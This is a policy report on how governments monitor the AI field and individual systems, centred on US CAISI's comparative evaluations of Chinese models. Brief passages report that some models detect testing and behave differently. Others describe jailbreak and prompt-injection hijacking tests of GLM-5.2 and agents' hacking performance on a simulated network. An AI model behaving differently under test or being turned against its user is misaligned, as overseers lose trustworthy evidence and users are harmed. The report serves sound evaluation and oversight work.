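# How governments monitor the AI landscape, and how that relates to monitoring individual AI systems

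## What it means to monitor the AI landscape and to monitor one system

Governments gather information about artificial intelligence (AI) at two levels. Landscape monitoring, which some authors call ecosystem monitoring, is repeated and comparable measurement across many developers, systems and users to inform policy. It covers what AI models can do, which companies build and sell them, who uses them, and what goes wrong. System monitoring means watching how one AI system or model behaves after its release, and how people use it. Governments either do this themselves or require the companies responsible to do it.

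Both kinds of monitoring depend on measurement. The usual definitions of measurement and monitoring come from an early proposal, *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), by Whittlestone, a Cambridge researcher, and Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. It defines measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as continuing to measure it over time. For example, testing a face recognition product once is measurement, but repeating the same test every few months is monitoring, which is needed to tell whether the product is getting better or worse. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), a paper on what the British government could do, uses both definitions.

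### One hospital's tool, and everyone's

A hospital might use software to flag possible tumours on chest scans. The company that built the model inside the software is the developer, the company that sells the tool under its own name is the provider, and the hospital, which uses the tool in its own work, is the deployer. Anyone monitoring this system wants to know whether it still finds the tumours that experienced radiologists find, whether its accuracy fell when the hospital bought a new scanner, and whether doctors have stopped checking scans carefully because they trust it. Almost all the evidence is in the hospital's records and the provider's logs.

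An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, such as when an AI tool that reads medical scans misses a tumour and treatment starts too late. Each law sets its own threshold for what counts as an incident. A hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly have led, or could lead, to an incident, such as a software update that makes the tool skip one type of scan until a technician notices. Counts of incidents or hazards mean little unless they are divided by the amount of use, called exposure. Four missed tumours in 500 scans would be alarming, but four in 500,000 might be fewer than radiologists would miss.

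A health ministry, by contrast, needs to know how many hospitals use tools like this, which suppliers they use, and what the results are for patients. Surveys can answer some of these questions. According to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, which draws on data from 2,203 hospitals, 81% of US hospitals used some form of AI in 2025. That includes 66% that used predictive AI, which estimates the chance of an outcome such as a patient's deterioration, and 77% that used generative AI, which produces text or other content.

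Those percentages show a pattern that no hospital could see from its own wards, though not whether any tool reads scans correctly. Among hospitals with predictive models, 74% got at least some of them from the company that supplies their electronic patient records, and over half of all the hospitals ran records software from a single company, Epic. A fault in a widely shared model would look like many small local problems, and only someone comparing hospitals would recognise them as a single fault.

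Some landscape surveys include questions about the monitoring of individual systems. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* uses a survey in which hospitals reported what proportion of their predictive AI they had evaluated on their own data for accuracy, for bias, and through monitoring after the tool went live. The answers show how common such checks are, but not what the checks found.

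| | Landscape monitoring | System monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Object watched | Many developers, systems and users | One system or model and the people who use it |
| Typical question | How many hospitals use diagnostic AI, whose, and with what results? | Does this tool still read scans correctly in this hospital? |
| Who holds the data | Scattered among companies, cloud hosts, users, statistical offices and news archives | Mostly the provider and the deployer |
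| Legal power | Often only surveys and polite requests; sometimes compulsory questionnaires or registration | Duties on the provider or deployer, with inspection behind them |
| Speed | Usually months or years between readings | From seconds, for an automatic alarm, to months |
| Action that follows | A new rule, research money, a closer look at one sector | A repair, a restriction on use, withdrawal of the tool |

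Monitoring the AI landscape and monitoring one system sometimes overlap. A registry, for example, is an official list in which developers or deployers must enter their systems or models. Each entry describes one system or model, but the list as a whole describes a field.

### Market surveillance, post-market monitoring and market studies

In EU law, "market surveillance" means checks by public authorities that products on the market obey the rules, although the term sounds like a study of the AI business. An inspector who demands the test records of the tumour tool is doing market surveillance. Post-market monitoring, also a term in EU law, is the provider's own duty to collect and analyse data on its system after selling it or putting it into use. Both concern particular systems, whereas a market study is an inquiry by a competition or consumer authority into how a whole industry works.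 In such a study, the authority might examine whether hospitals can realistically change supplier, but would probably never discover that one supplier's tool misreads scans.

The meaning of "post-deployment monitoring" varies even more. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) uses the term for almost anything a government might learn about AI after release, including how fast each industry adopts it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-4 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), limits the term to monitoring the system and the components that interact with it directly. The report classes measures of adoption and economic trends as monitoring of the AI ecosystem.

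### Why measure the whole field

Whittlestone and Clark base their case for landscape monitoring on technologies that companies spread widely before governments were ready for them. Their examples are facial recognition, deepfakes (fabricated or altered video), biased language software and recommendation systems that may radicalise viewers. Officials were learning about AI mainly by convening experts, which Whittlestone and Clark thought too slow and haphazard. Yet these technologies had been in research for more than a decade, much of it public, and researchers had been measuring their progress. A government that followed results on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, could have anticipated commercial face recognition and funded work on its biases earlier.

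Face recognition also shows how a single check can grow into monitoring. In 2018 the Gender Shades project tested commercial systems from companies including IBM and Microsoft and found that they performed unevenly across genders and skin types. IBM updated its product in response. A year later NIST tested more than a hundred systems, found large demographic differences in performance, and published some 1,200 pages of supplementary technical analysis. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to turn such occasional audits into a continuous stream of results. Governments could then use the same tests as evidence about a single product's compliance and, by comparing a hundred scores over several years, to see whether the field is improving.

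They proposed six uses for monitoring. Governments could check deployed systems against regulation, publish rankings that reward good ones, standardise impact assessments, compare countries, direct research money, and get early warning of change. The funding use is the most concrete. Where researchers publish a lot but test scores barely move, the field has hit an obstacle and may need targeted help. Where scores rise quickly and few people are working, extra money could have a large effect. Governments could also compare trends to learn what no single trend shows. For example, if AI tools for attacking computer networks were advancing faster than tools for defending them, a government could fund defence before the attacks arrived.

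Whittlestone and Clark predicted that without such a programme, companies would exploit the gap to release technology whose harms fall on others, governments would legislate in a hurry after each surprise, and private firms would fund measurement that suits their commercial interests. The Ada Lovelace Institute added that a government has less reason to rush to deploy a dangerous system if it knows a rival is nowhere near deploying one. That is plausible, but evidence that a rival is close could just as easily speed up the race.

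*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues for tracking capabilities so that officials know when to step in before anyone builds a catastrophically dangerous system. It proposes, at minimum, mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, along with legal protection for employees who speak out. Otherwise, a company could train and release such a system without officials knowing it existed.

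### What there is to count

The Ada Lovelace Institute sorted the measurable properties of AI into five kinds. Applied to the tumour tool, they look like this:

- Inputs, such as the scans, chips, energy and expert labour that went into building it.
- Facts about the data and the model, such as who developed it and where, its size and its design.
- Facts about process, such as which tests the developer ran, with what scores, and whether an ethics committee or a safety checklist played any part.
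- Direct outputs and outcomes, such as the number of patients scanned, the revenue, and known accidents.
- Externalities, meaning effects on people outside the transaction or on society, such as carbon emissions, lost privacy, or radiologists whose skills fade from disuse.

Most of these can be recorded for one system and then added up across many, so the list works at both levels. The last item is harder to monitor, because log files don't record a radiologist's loss of skill and a single hospital may not notice it for years.

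Training compute has attracted more attention than any other input. It is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually written as a power of ten such as 10^26. Research on language models had linked greater compute to greater capability, and large clusters of chips are easier to find than talent or data. So a record of who is using a lot of compute can show early who may soon have a powerful model. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that compute could become a weaker proxy for capability as developers learn to train capable models with less of it or turn to specialised models.

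Stein and colleagues instead organized the information by following a model down its supply chain. The first layer covers integration, meaning which companies build a given model into their products and in which industries. The second covers how people use those products, such as what doctors ask an AI medical assistant to do. The third covers incidents and wider impacts. They argue that these layers are much more useful together than separately. A rising number of incidents may mean that a tool has become more dangerous, or only that more hospitals have bought it, and the usage layer shows which. They also wanted each finding to lead to a response, such as a changed safeguard or a warning label. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly combines population data on a drug with individual doctors' observations, and can then order a new warning or remove the drug from sale.

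The proposed starter requests are modest. Companies hosting models could report how much use comes from each industry and region, and how many minutes a month the service is down. Application companies could report what people use a product for and how much it can do through other tools, such as a web browser. Developers could report how many requests they refuse and how many accounts they close for misuse. The proposal usefully lists a drawback for almost every item. For example, having to report misuse gives a company a reason to detect less of it.

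### Who counts already

Much of the extensive private measurement of AI consists of capability evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do. The most common kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that produces a score. The Ada Lovelace Institute doubted that governments could rely on benchmarks alone. If test questions have leaked into a model's training data, by accident or on purpose, the score measures memorization. The score also doesn't show how the developer achieved it or whether anyone else could reproduce it, and few tests in 2023 dealt with bias or effects on society. Three years later, *The Closing Window* also argues that benchmarks often fail to capture the capabilities that matter.

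The broader trackers had more ordinary weaknesses when the Institute surveyed them in 2023. The *State of AI Report*, written by two venture capitalists, was readable and wide-ranging but reflected what they found interesting. Stanford University's AI Index published its raw data, but only once a year, so some of it was out of date by the time it appeared. The research group Epoch had assembled figures on more than 500 notable models going back to 1950, but its staff had to estimate figures that developers hadn't published, and the data could not include models nobody had announced. The AI Incident Database relied on news stories and volunteers' submissions, so it captured spectacular public failures better than small, constant ones. On the forecasting site Metaculus, some questions drew only a handful of forecasters, whose expertise was unclear. The European Commission's AI Watch was written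 for policymakers, but it mostly covered Europe and had no live data.

Governments can promise to exist in ten years' time and can compel disclosure, neither of which these projects could do. The power to compel disclosure matters more, because much of this monitoring depends on figures that only companies hold.

### Getting at what companies hold

In 2021 Whittlestone and Clark thought that a government could do much of its monitoring of the AI landscape with publicly available material. AI researchers posted most of their papers openly, and officials could buy commercial products and test them like any other customer. They said they were not asking for privileged access to companies' intellectual property, though they allowed for some confidential exchanges about security threats.

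That reply to the trade-secrets objection was soon outdated. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, hardware, training compute and training data, citing competition and safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute took this as proof that a government relying on voluntary publication would see only what companies chose to show. It proposed standard disclosure, compulsory where necessary, with cloud companies passing on information about their customers' use of compute. For sensitive material, it suggested that regulators give a company early guidance in exchange for advance notice of what its systems can do. If companies refused, the law could oblige them to report on systems above some threshold of risk. The Institute argued that a government can serve as a trusted intermediary, and that a democratic government has a better claim than a company to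 decide which information is too dangerous to share.

Stein and colleagues accept much of this but note that in other industries, government promises of full confidentiality led to conflicts between commercial interests and public safety. Publishing some information might even help competition by showing rivals which customers are unserved. They are pragmatic about whether governments should request information or require it. Voluntary arrangements are quick and flexible, and the British and American AI safety institutes had already used them to test models before release. But the companies that cooperate most will be over-represented in the results. Britain's Office for National Statistics offers a precedent for both approaches, since it receives aggregated data from payment companies and can require businesses to answer certain surveys under the Digital Economy Act 2017. The EU's AI Act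 already requires some reporting after sale.

Governments can't compel developers to hand over data they don't have, and the developer of an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, may not know who is using it. If users rent servers from a large cloud company, that company still holds usage data, but if they run the model on their own machines, the data are scattered among thousands of small operators and no one can realistically collect them.

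Regulators of particular industries can fill some of the gaps because they know what the numbers mean. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's hospital example, the British regulators of medical devices and of care quality already deal with makers of diagnostic equipment and understand how hospitals use it. Their tools include standard documentation for models, inspections and audits, incident reports, protection or rewards for whistleblowers, an ombudsman for complaints, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision. Regulators can learn from a sandbox how one product behaves, but not much about what happens once the whole market adopts it.

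General-purpose models complicate this division of labour. If the same model underlies a hospital assistant, a bank's chatbot and a school's tutoring program, three regulators may send its developer overlapping questions, and each may mistake a flaw shared by all three products for a problem with just one. The Institute proposed a central body to gather concerns from individual regulators, look for recurring problems, and take them to the developer. Of all the proposals, this one has the clearest mechanism for passing information from the monitoring of single systems to the monitoring of the landscape and back.

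### Cost, gaming and privacy

The most obvious objection is the expense. Setting up a sandbox usually takes at least six months, and almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed in one UN-backed inquiry had badly underestimated what theirs would need. Major British ombudsman schemes cost between the low tens of millions of pounds and about £250 million a year. All three proposals deal with this in roughly the same way, by starting small. Whittlestone and Clark would begin with extra funds for teams that already do similar work, and Stein and colleagues would begin by having officials read public reports of AI harm.

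The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed three pilots for Britain. The first was a national record of AI failures, including cases known only to regulators. The second was regular figures on compute, compiled from company accounts, customs duties, export controls and voluntary returns. The third was a request that companies tell the government before they begin large training runs for frontier models, the most capable general models of the day. Some of this had strong expert support. In a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, 96% agreed that frontier developers should report safety incidents and near misses to the state.

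Small pilots address the objection about starting costs better than the one about running costs, which rise with the number and complexity of systems. Pilots also guard against the possibility that a government creates a measurement office no policymaker listens to, which worried Whittlestone and Clark more than expense. To prevent this, they proposed tying each early project to a decision that a specific part of government has to make.

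The risk that companies will game the measures is harder to address. Whittlestone and Clark hoped that public rankings would push companies to compete on fairness, but a ranking that matters enough to change companies' behaviour also gives them a reason to cheat. Participants in NIST's workshops raised Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people make it a target, along with the habit of measuring whatever is easiest to see. The proposals offer partial defences. Governments can commission harder versions of familiar tests, like the image sets researchers built that defeat systems trained to do well on ImageNet, and check whether scores on the harder version keep pace with scores on the original. The Ada Lovelace Institute would also add measures such as replicability and performance on unfamiliar data. A company can still optimise for several measures at once, but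 it is harder to do so without improving the product.

Privacy limits the use of the most informative source, the record of what people type into AI systems. Stein and colleagues suggest asking users to donate their conversations or removing identifying details from the records. But donors know that someone will read what they write, so they are not typical users, and removing details makes the records less useful.

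### What remains out of sight

Rao and colleagues tried to find out, for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whether anyone can yet do the work underlying these plans well for a single system, which is a fair test of the plans. The center held three workshops in 2025, with 33 federal specialists, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a larger consortium, and reviewed 87 papers. Rao and colleagues divided monitoring into six questions: whether a system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it resists attack and misuse, whether it complies with the rules, and what its large-scale effects are.

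They found no trusted common standards for methods or tools. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one participant said. Others did not know which commercial monitoring products had been independently assessed, or where to report a model's bad behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Each public incident database applies its own criteria. There are also basic technical gaps. A hospital needs a baseline from the day it installed a tool, and correct answers to compare against, to notice that the tool's performance has slipped. Those answers are often late, expensive or never available. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and may behave differently.

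These findings come from practitioners' remarks and a selective reading of the literature, so they show which problems exist but not how common each one is. Still, a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published research concerned how people interact with AI systems, which Rao and colleagues read as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the topic. For the tumour tool, these interactions would include the doctor gradually ceasing to check its results.

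Monitoring the wider field also has blind spots. Developers first use their most capable models internally, where outsiders cannot observe them, and there is still no settled way to measure how much AI research those models now do. Determined users can evade most tracking methods, for example by spreading their activity across several accounts or damaging the hidden marks that identify AI-generated images. AI agents, which carry out tasks online with little supervision, now interact with one another in ways that people barely follow. Open-weight models, some only a few months behind the best closed ones, are "harder to monitor and impossible to retract," as a NIST participant put it.

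Some harm goes undetected at both levels. Incident reports work when an identifiable event harms someone. But suppose the tumour tool is slightly less accurate for one group of patients in every hospital that uses it. No single case looks like a failure, so nobody files a report, and each hospital sees too few such patients to notice the difference. Adoption surveys would show only that the tool is widely used. To find the problem, someone would have to pool results from many hospitals, which works only if they have measured the same thing in the same way.

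## The United States: comparing the capabilities of frontier models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small team at NIST in the US Commerce Department, has tried to measure the capabilities of frontier models in a comparable way. CAISI, which held the 2025 workshops on monitoring, evaluates models one at a time, using the same tests under similar conditions, and combines the results to describe the field as a whole. The Biden administration set up the team as the AI Safety Institute. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump had ordered the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026).

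The center studies the whole field because Trump's AI Action Plan requires it to publish evaluations of frontier models from China, and to assess how widely people adopt foreign AI and how the international competition stands. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced an early result, a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model won on almost every benchmark, with its largest leads in software engineering and hacking. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, declared that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Statistical agencies don't usually present their figures like this, which is a reason to look closely at how the center produces its own.

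CAISI's access to a model depends on the developer. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so CAISI can download a model and run it on its own cloud servers without asking anyone. American companies keep the weights of their best models private, so CAISI has to test them through the companies' cloud services. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tested versions of the American models without the outer layer of safeguards that the public versions have, to see the most they could do. The American half of such a comparison therefore depends on the companies' voluntary cooperation.

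### Nine tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek's open-weight model V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains, and it published the results on 1 May (CAISI, 2026). The table shows them alongside those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison.

| Domain | Benchmark | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve 285 difficult hacking puzzles | 71% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |
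| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | Fix real faults that users reported in public software | 81% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | Rewrite a program in a different programming language | 78% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | Answer olympiad and research-style problems | 79% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions | 96% | 90% |
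| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Solve unfamiliar abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | Solve competition problems | 100% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | Solve competition problems | 96% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | Solve competition problems | 99% | 96% |

Two of these tests guard against leaked questions. CAISI built PortBench and has not shared its tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation calls its version of ARC-AGI-2 "semi-private" because a limited number of outsiders may have seen the tasks. CAISI also committed to the full set of tests beforehand, so it could not drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well.

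A badly configured model can look weaker than it is, so the center used DeepSeek's recommended settings and first checked that it could reproduce the company's own score on GPQA-Diamond. When CAISI later tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores on the mathematics tests were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommended. In the DeepSeek evaluation, the center also capped how much text a model could read and write on each hacking or programming task.

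### One scale for models and tasks

Nine percentages per model are hard to turn into a trend, especially since old tests become too easy and evaluators replace them. CAISI's solution comes from educational testing. If one student scores 70% on a hard exam and another scores 80% on an easy one, the percentages don't show who knows more. Item response theory estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions, and uses the simplest version of the theory:

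p = σ(θ − δ)

- p is the probability that a particular model solves a particular task.
- θ (theta) is the model's capability, a single number that applies to every task.
- δ (delta) is the task's difficulty, on the same scale as θ.
- σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where e is about 2.718. It converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

When a model's capability θ equals a task's difficulty δ, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. That chance is 88% if θ is two units higher than δ and 12% if it is two units lower.

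CAISI infers θ and δ from a large grid of which models solved which tasks, using a computer to find the values that fit the grid best. A task that only the strongest models solve gets a high δ, and a model that solves many such tasks gets a high θ. A model doesn't need to be run on every benchmark, because the models run on both an old benchmark and a new one link the two. The chart in the V4 Pro evaluation drew on 16 benchmarks and 35 models. The fit weights the five domains equally, and weights the benchmarks within each domain equally.

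The published scores are θ converted into points, like the Elo ratings used for chess players. GPT-5.5 has 1260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800. In the statistical model, the odds of success on a task, p/(1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their capabilities. CAISI set the scale so that a 400-point difference corresponds to tenfold odds. The 460-point gap therefore means that GPT-5.5's odds of success on a given task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

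If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds of success are 1 to 1. GPT-5.5's odds are then about 14 to 1, so it solves the task about 93% of the time. On a harder task that DeepSeek solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 61% of the time. On an easier task that DeepSeek solves 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should reach 99%, a difference few users would notice.

Each score has a margin of 28 points either way, at 95% confidence. If the two errors are independent, the gap is probably between 420 and 500 points, or 11 to 18 times the odds. The margin covers statistical noise, but not the possibility that the formula is too simple. The formula treats GPT-5.5's advantage as the same on every task, but the table shows no advantage on one mathematics contest and more than double DeepSeek's score on the hacking puzzles. CAISI chose this version because it is simple and predicts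 results well, but a model with one great strength and one great weakness gets a middling score that doesn't reflect its ability in either area.

NIST guidance, as reported by ExecutiveGov, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. GPT-5.5 scored 71% on 285 particular puzzles. How well it would do on hacking tasks in general has to be estimated separately, and that estimate has its own uncertainty.

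### Eight months behind, or six, or fewer

CAISI's main finding was that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, because it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. In its technical report, DeepSeek rated the model as level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both about two months old. CAISI also drew straight trend lines through each country's successive record-holding models.

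Critics doubted the widening gap those lines showed. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasted CAISI's results with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which showed a roughly constant gap, and said CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". After Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, the education company DeepLearning.AI's article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* argued that open-weight models were still catching up with the best closed ones.

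Politics may have influenced the presentation, but the measures would disagree even without it. The choice of tests accounts for much of the difference between CAISI's and DeepSeek's assessments. V4 Pro scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and 44% on PortBench, which is unpublished. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, dropped by a similar amount, from 73% to 41%, so the drop alone doesn't show that DeepSeek trained on the public questions. PortBench seems to separate the strongest models from the rest better than the older test does, whichever country they come from.

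The gap also depends on how the tests are weighted. Of the nine tests, one covered cyber, one covered abstract reasoning, and three covered mathematics. Because the domains count equally, the cyber and abstract reasoning tests each weighed more than any one mathematics test, and they were among DeepSeek's worst results. An index that gave mathematics more weight would show a smaller gap.

The size of the measured lead also depends on the scale. A model that improves from 90% to 99% on a test gains nine percentage points, but more than 400 points on CAISI's scale, because its odds of success rise from 9:1 to 99:1. An index that averages percentages will therefore show a smaller lead on tasks that both countries' models mostly solve. If progress is accelerating, the gap in points will grow even if the Chinese industry stays exactly eight months behind.

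CAISI's estimate of the gap fell from eight months to six in its next assessment. In July, the center found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before GLM-5.2 came out. In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. Some of the change in the overall gap is probably real progress, but the July scale also left out abstract reasoning, a domain in which V4 Pro had done badly. Two assessments using slightly different scales are not enough to establish a trend.

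Narrow tests can make the gap look smaller again. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) described trials by the software companies Semgrep and Graphistry in which GLM-5.2 was competitive at detecting vulnerabilities and investigating security problems. GLM-5.2 did much worse in CAISI's ExploitBench results, scoring 21% against 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. ExploitBench tests whether a model can build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a known flaw. The two sets of results are compatible because a model can be good at finding flaws and much worse at exploiting them.

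In 2025 CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. By May 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more.

### What an assessment adds to the score

The GLM-5.2 assessment also covered the model's safeguards, which capability scores don't measure. CAISI sent the model 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, and it refused most of them, even when CAISI used a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around refusals. But it refused none of ten exploit-building tasks that had no openly malicious purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI then tested it against 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, which hide instructions in an email or document to turn an AI agent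 against its user, and none succeeded.

Because GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, anyone running it can remove its refusals altogether. This finding about one system changes what the trend line means for policy. If open-weight models reach a given level of hacking skill a few months after closed ones, and their safeguards can be removed, defenders have roughly those few months to fix their software.

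CAISI tested the next important Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which also publishes its own trend reports. Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported the first results on 23 July. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2 in the same comparison. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any program on the target. The best models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

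The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable models had done so in six and seven out of ten.

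UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. They noted that the simulation was easier than reality because it had no active defenders, no penalty for actions that would set off alarms, and a route to the end that its designers had deliberately built in. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes could run only some of their tests, and they estimated its place on the common scale from ExploitBench alone. Item response scoring can produce an estimate from so little evidence, but the margin of error was wider than for the other models.

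### Downloads as a measure of adoption

Because test scores don't measure how many people use a model, CAISI also counted downloads and queries to track the adoption of Chinese models. In September 2025, it found that downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing sites had grown by nearly 1,000% since January, to almost eleven times as many. The growth looks dramatic partly because the count starts with the release of R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, people sent DeepSeek V3.1 97.5 million queries through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, in the four weeks after its release. That was about 25% more than an American open-weight model had received in its first month.

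For Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI compared models' downloads at the same age, which is fairer than comparing totals. One month after release, users had downloaded it from Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing site, only 10% as often as DeepSeek R1 and less than 5% as often as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Kimi K2 Thinking was China's most capable model at its release, so a more capable model is not always more widely adopted.

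Downloads are still a rough measure of use. One copy may serve a million customers or sit unused on a disk, and automated systems may download the same files repeatedly. Closed models have no downloads to count, so analysts cannot use them to compare DeepSeek with ChatGPT. Much of a model's use may also happen under another name. For example, The Decoder reports that the developers of the coding tool Cursor built their own model on top of a Chinese open-weight one. Programmers who use Cursor would not appear in the original model's download count.

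In one chart, Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* classifies popular derivative models by the location of the base model's developer, so an American company's adaptation of a Chinese model counts as Chinese. Classifying them by the adapter's location would give a different balance between countries. Query counts are closer to the exposure figures needed to calculate incident rates, but OpenRouter handles only part of the traffic.

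CAISI's assessments of V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no adoption figures. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's web page, still lists the adoption of foreign systems among the center's duties.

### Executive Order 14409 and the classified tests

In June 2026 the Trump administration began to make the testing of the most capable models secret. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), chose the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to lead the work. It gave them 60 days to create a classified process for benchmarking the hacking capabilities of AI models. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, was only to be consulted. The NSA director, after consulting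 other officials, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

Developers can choose to ask whether a model they are building qualifies, and to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order may not be interpreted as creating a compulsory licence for new models. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking capabilities.

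The research service pointed out that important developers might decline to join, that 30 days might be too short to find the risks, and that the order provided no new money. A store of sensitive details about models could also attract attackers. The scope is also narrow for landscape monitoring. A classified series about hacking could not replace CAISI's comparisons of models in science, mathematics and software engineering, even for officials allowed to read it.

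The White House finalised the voluntary framework in early August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*) but had not published it five weeks later (CBS News, 2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained 132 pages of records in September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The administration later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the group (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Outsiders therefore do not know the test results or most of the rules.

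### What CAISI stopped publishing

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the story, which relied on unnamed sources. CAISI was to keep testing models internally and sharing results with other agencies. Some officials objected that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

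The pause was either incomplete or temporary. CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July, a month after the reported instruction, and released it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). The Kimi K3 results followed six days later, and the two institutes updated them on 12 August. Perhaps the instruction covered only American models, or officials made an exception for Chinese ones, which the AI Action Plan requires the center to write about, but no public document confirms either explanation.

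The assessments seem to have stopped after Kimi K3. NIST's list of AI news showed no later one in early December, though that list is incomplete, since it omits the GLM-5.2 assessment. The center's own page also still displayed GLM-5.2 as its news in late November. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that Z.ai had announced a successor to GLM-5.2 in August and claimed that it rivalled the top American models in coding. Neither NIST page lists an assessment of the new model.

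The public no longer gets new test results, but the center has continued to publish advice on methods. In October it and the two security agencies issued NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents, during training or testing, do significant things that nobody instructed them to do. The practices include monitoring for unexpected activity, notifying the government and sharing information publicly, so information about a single system could in principle reach the people who monitor the whole field. On 24 November NIST released *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on measuring how much AI adds to what people can do, which is open for comment until February 2027.

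### The argument over secrecy

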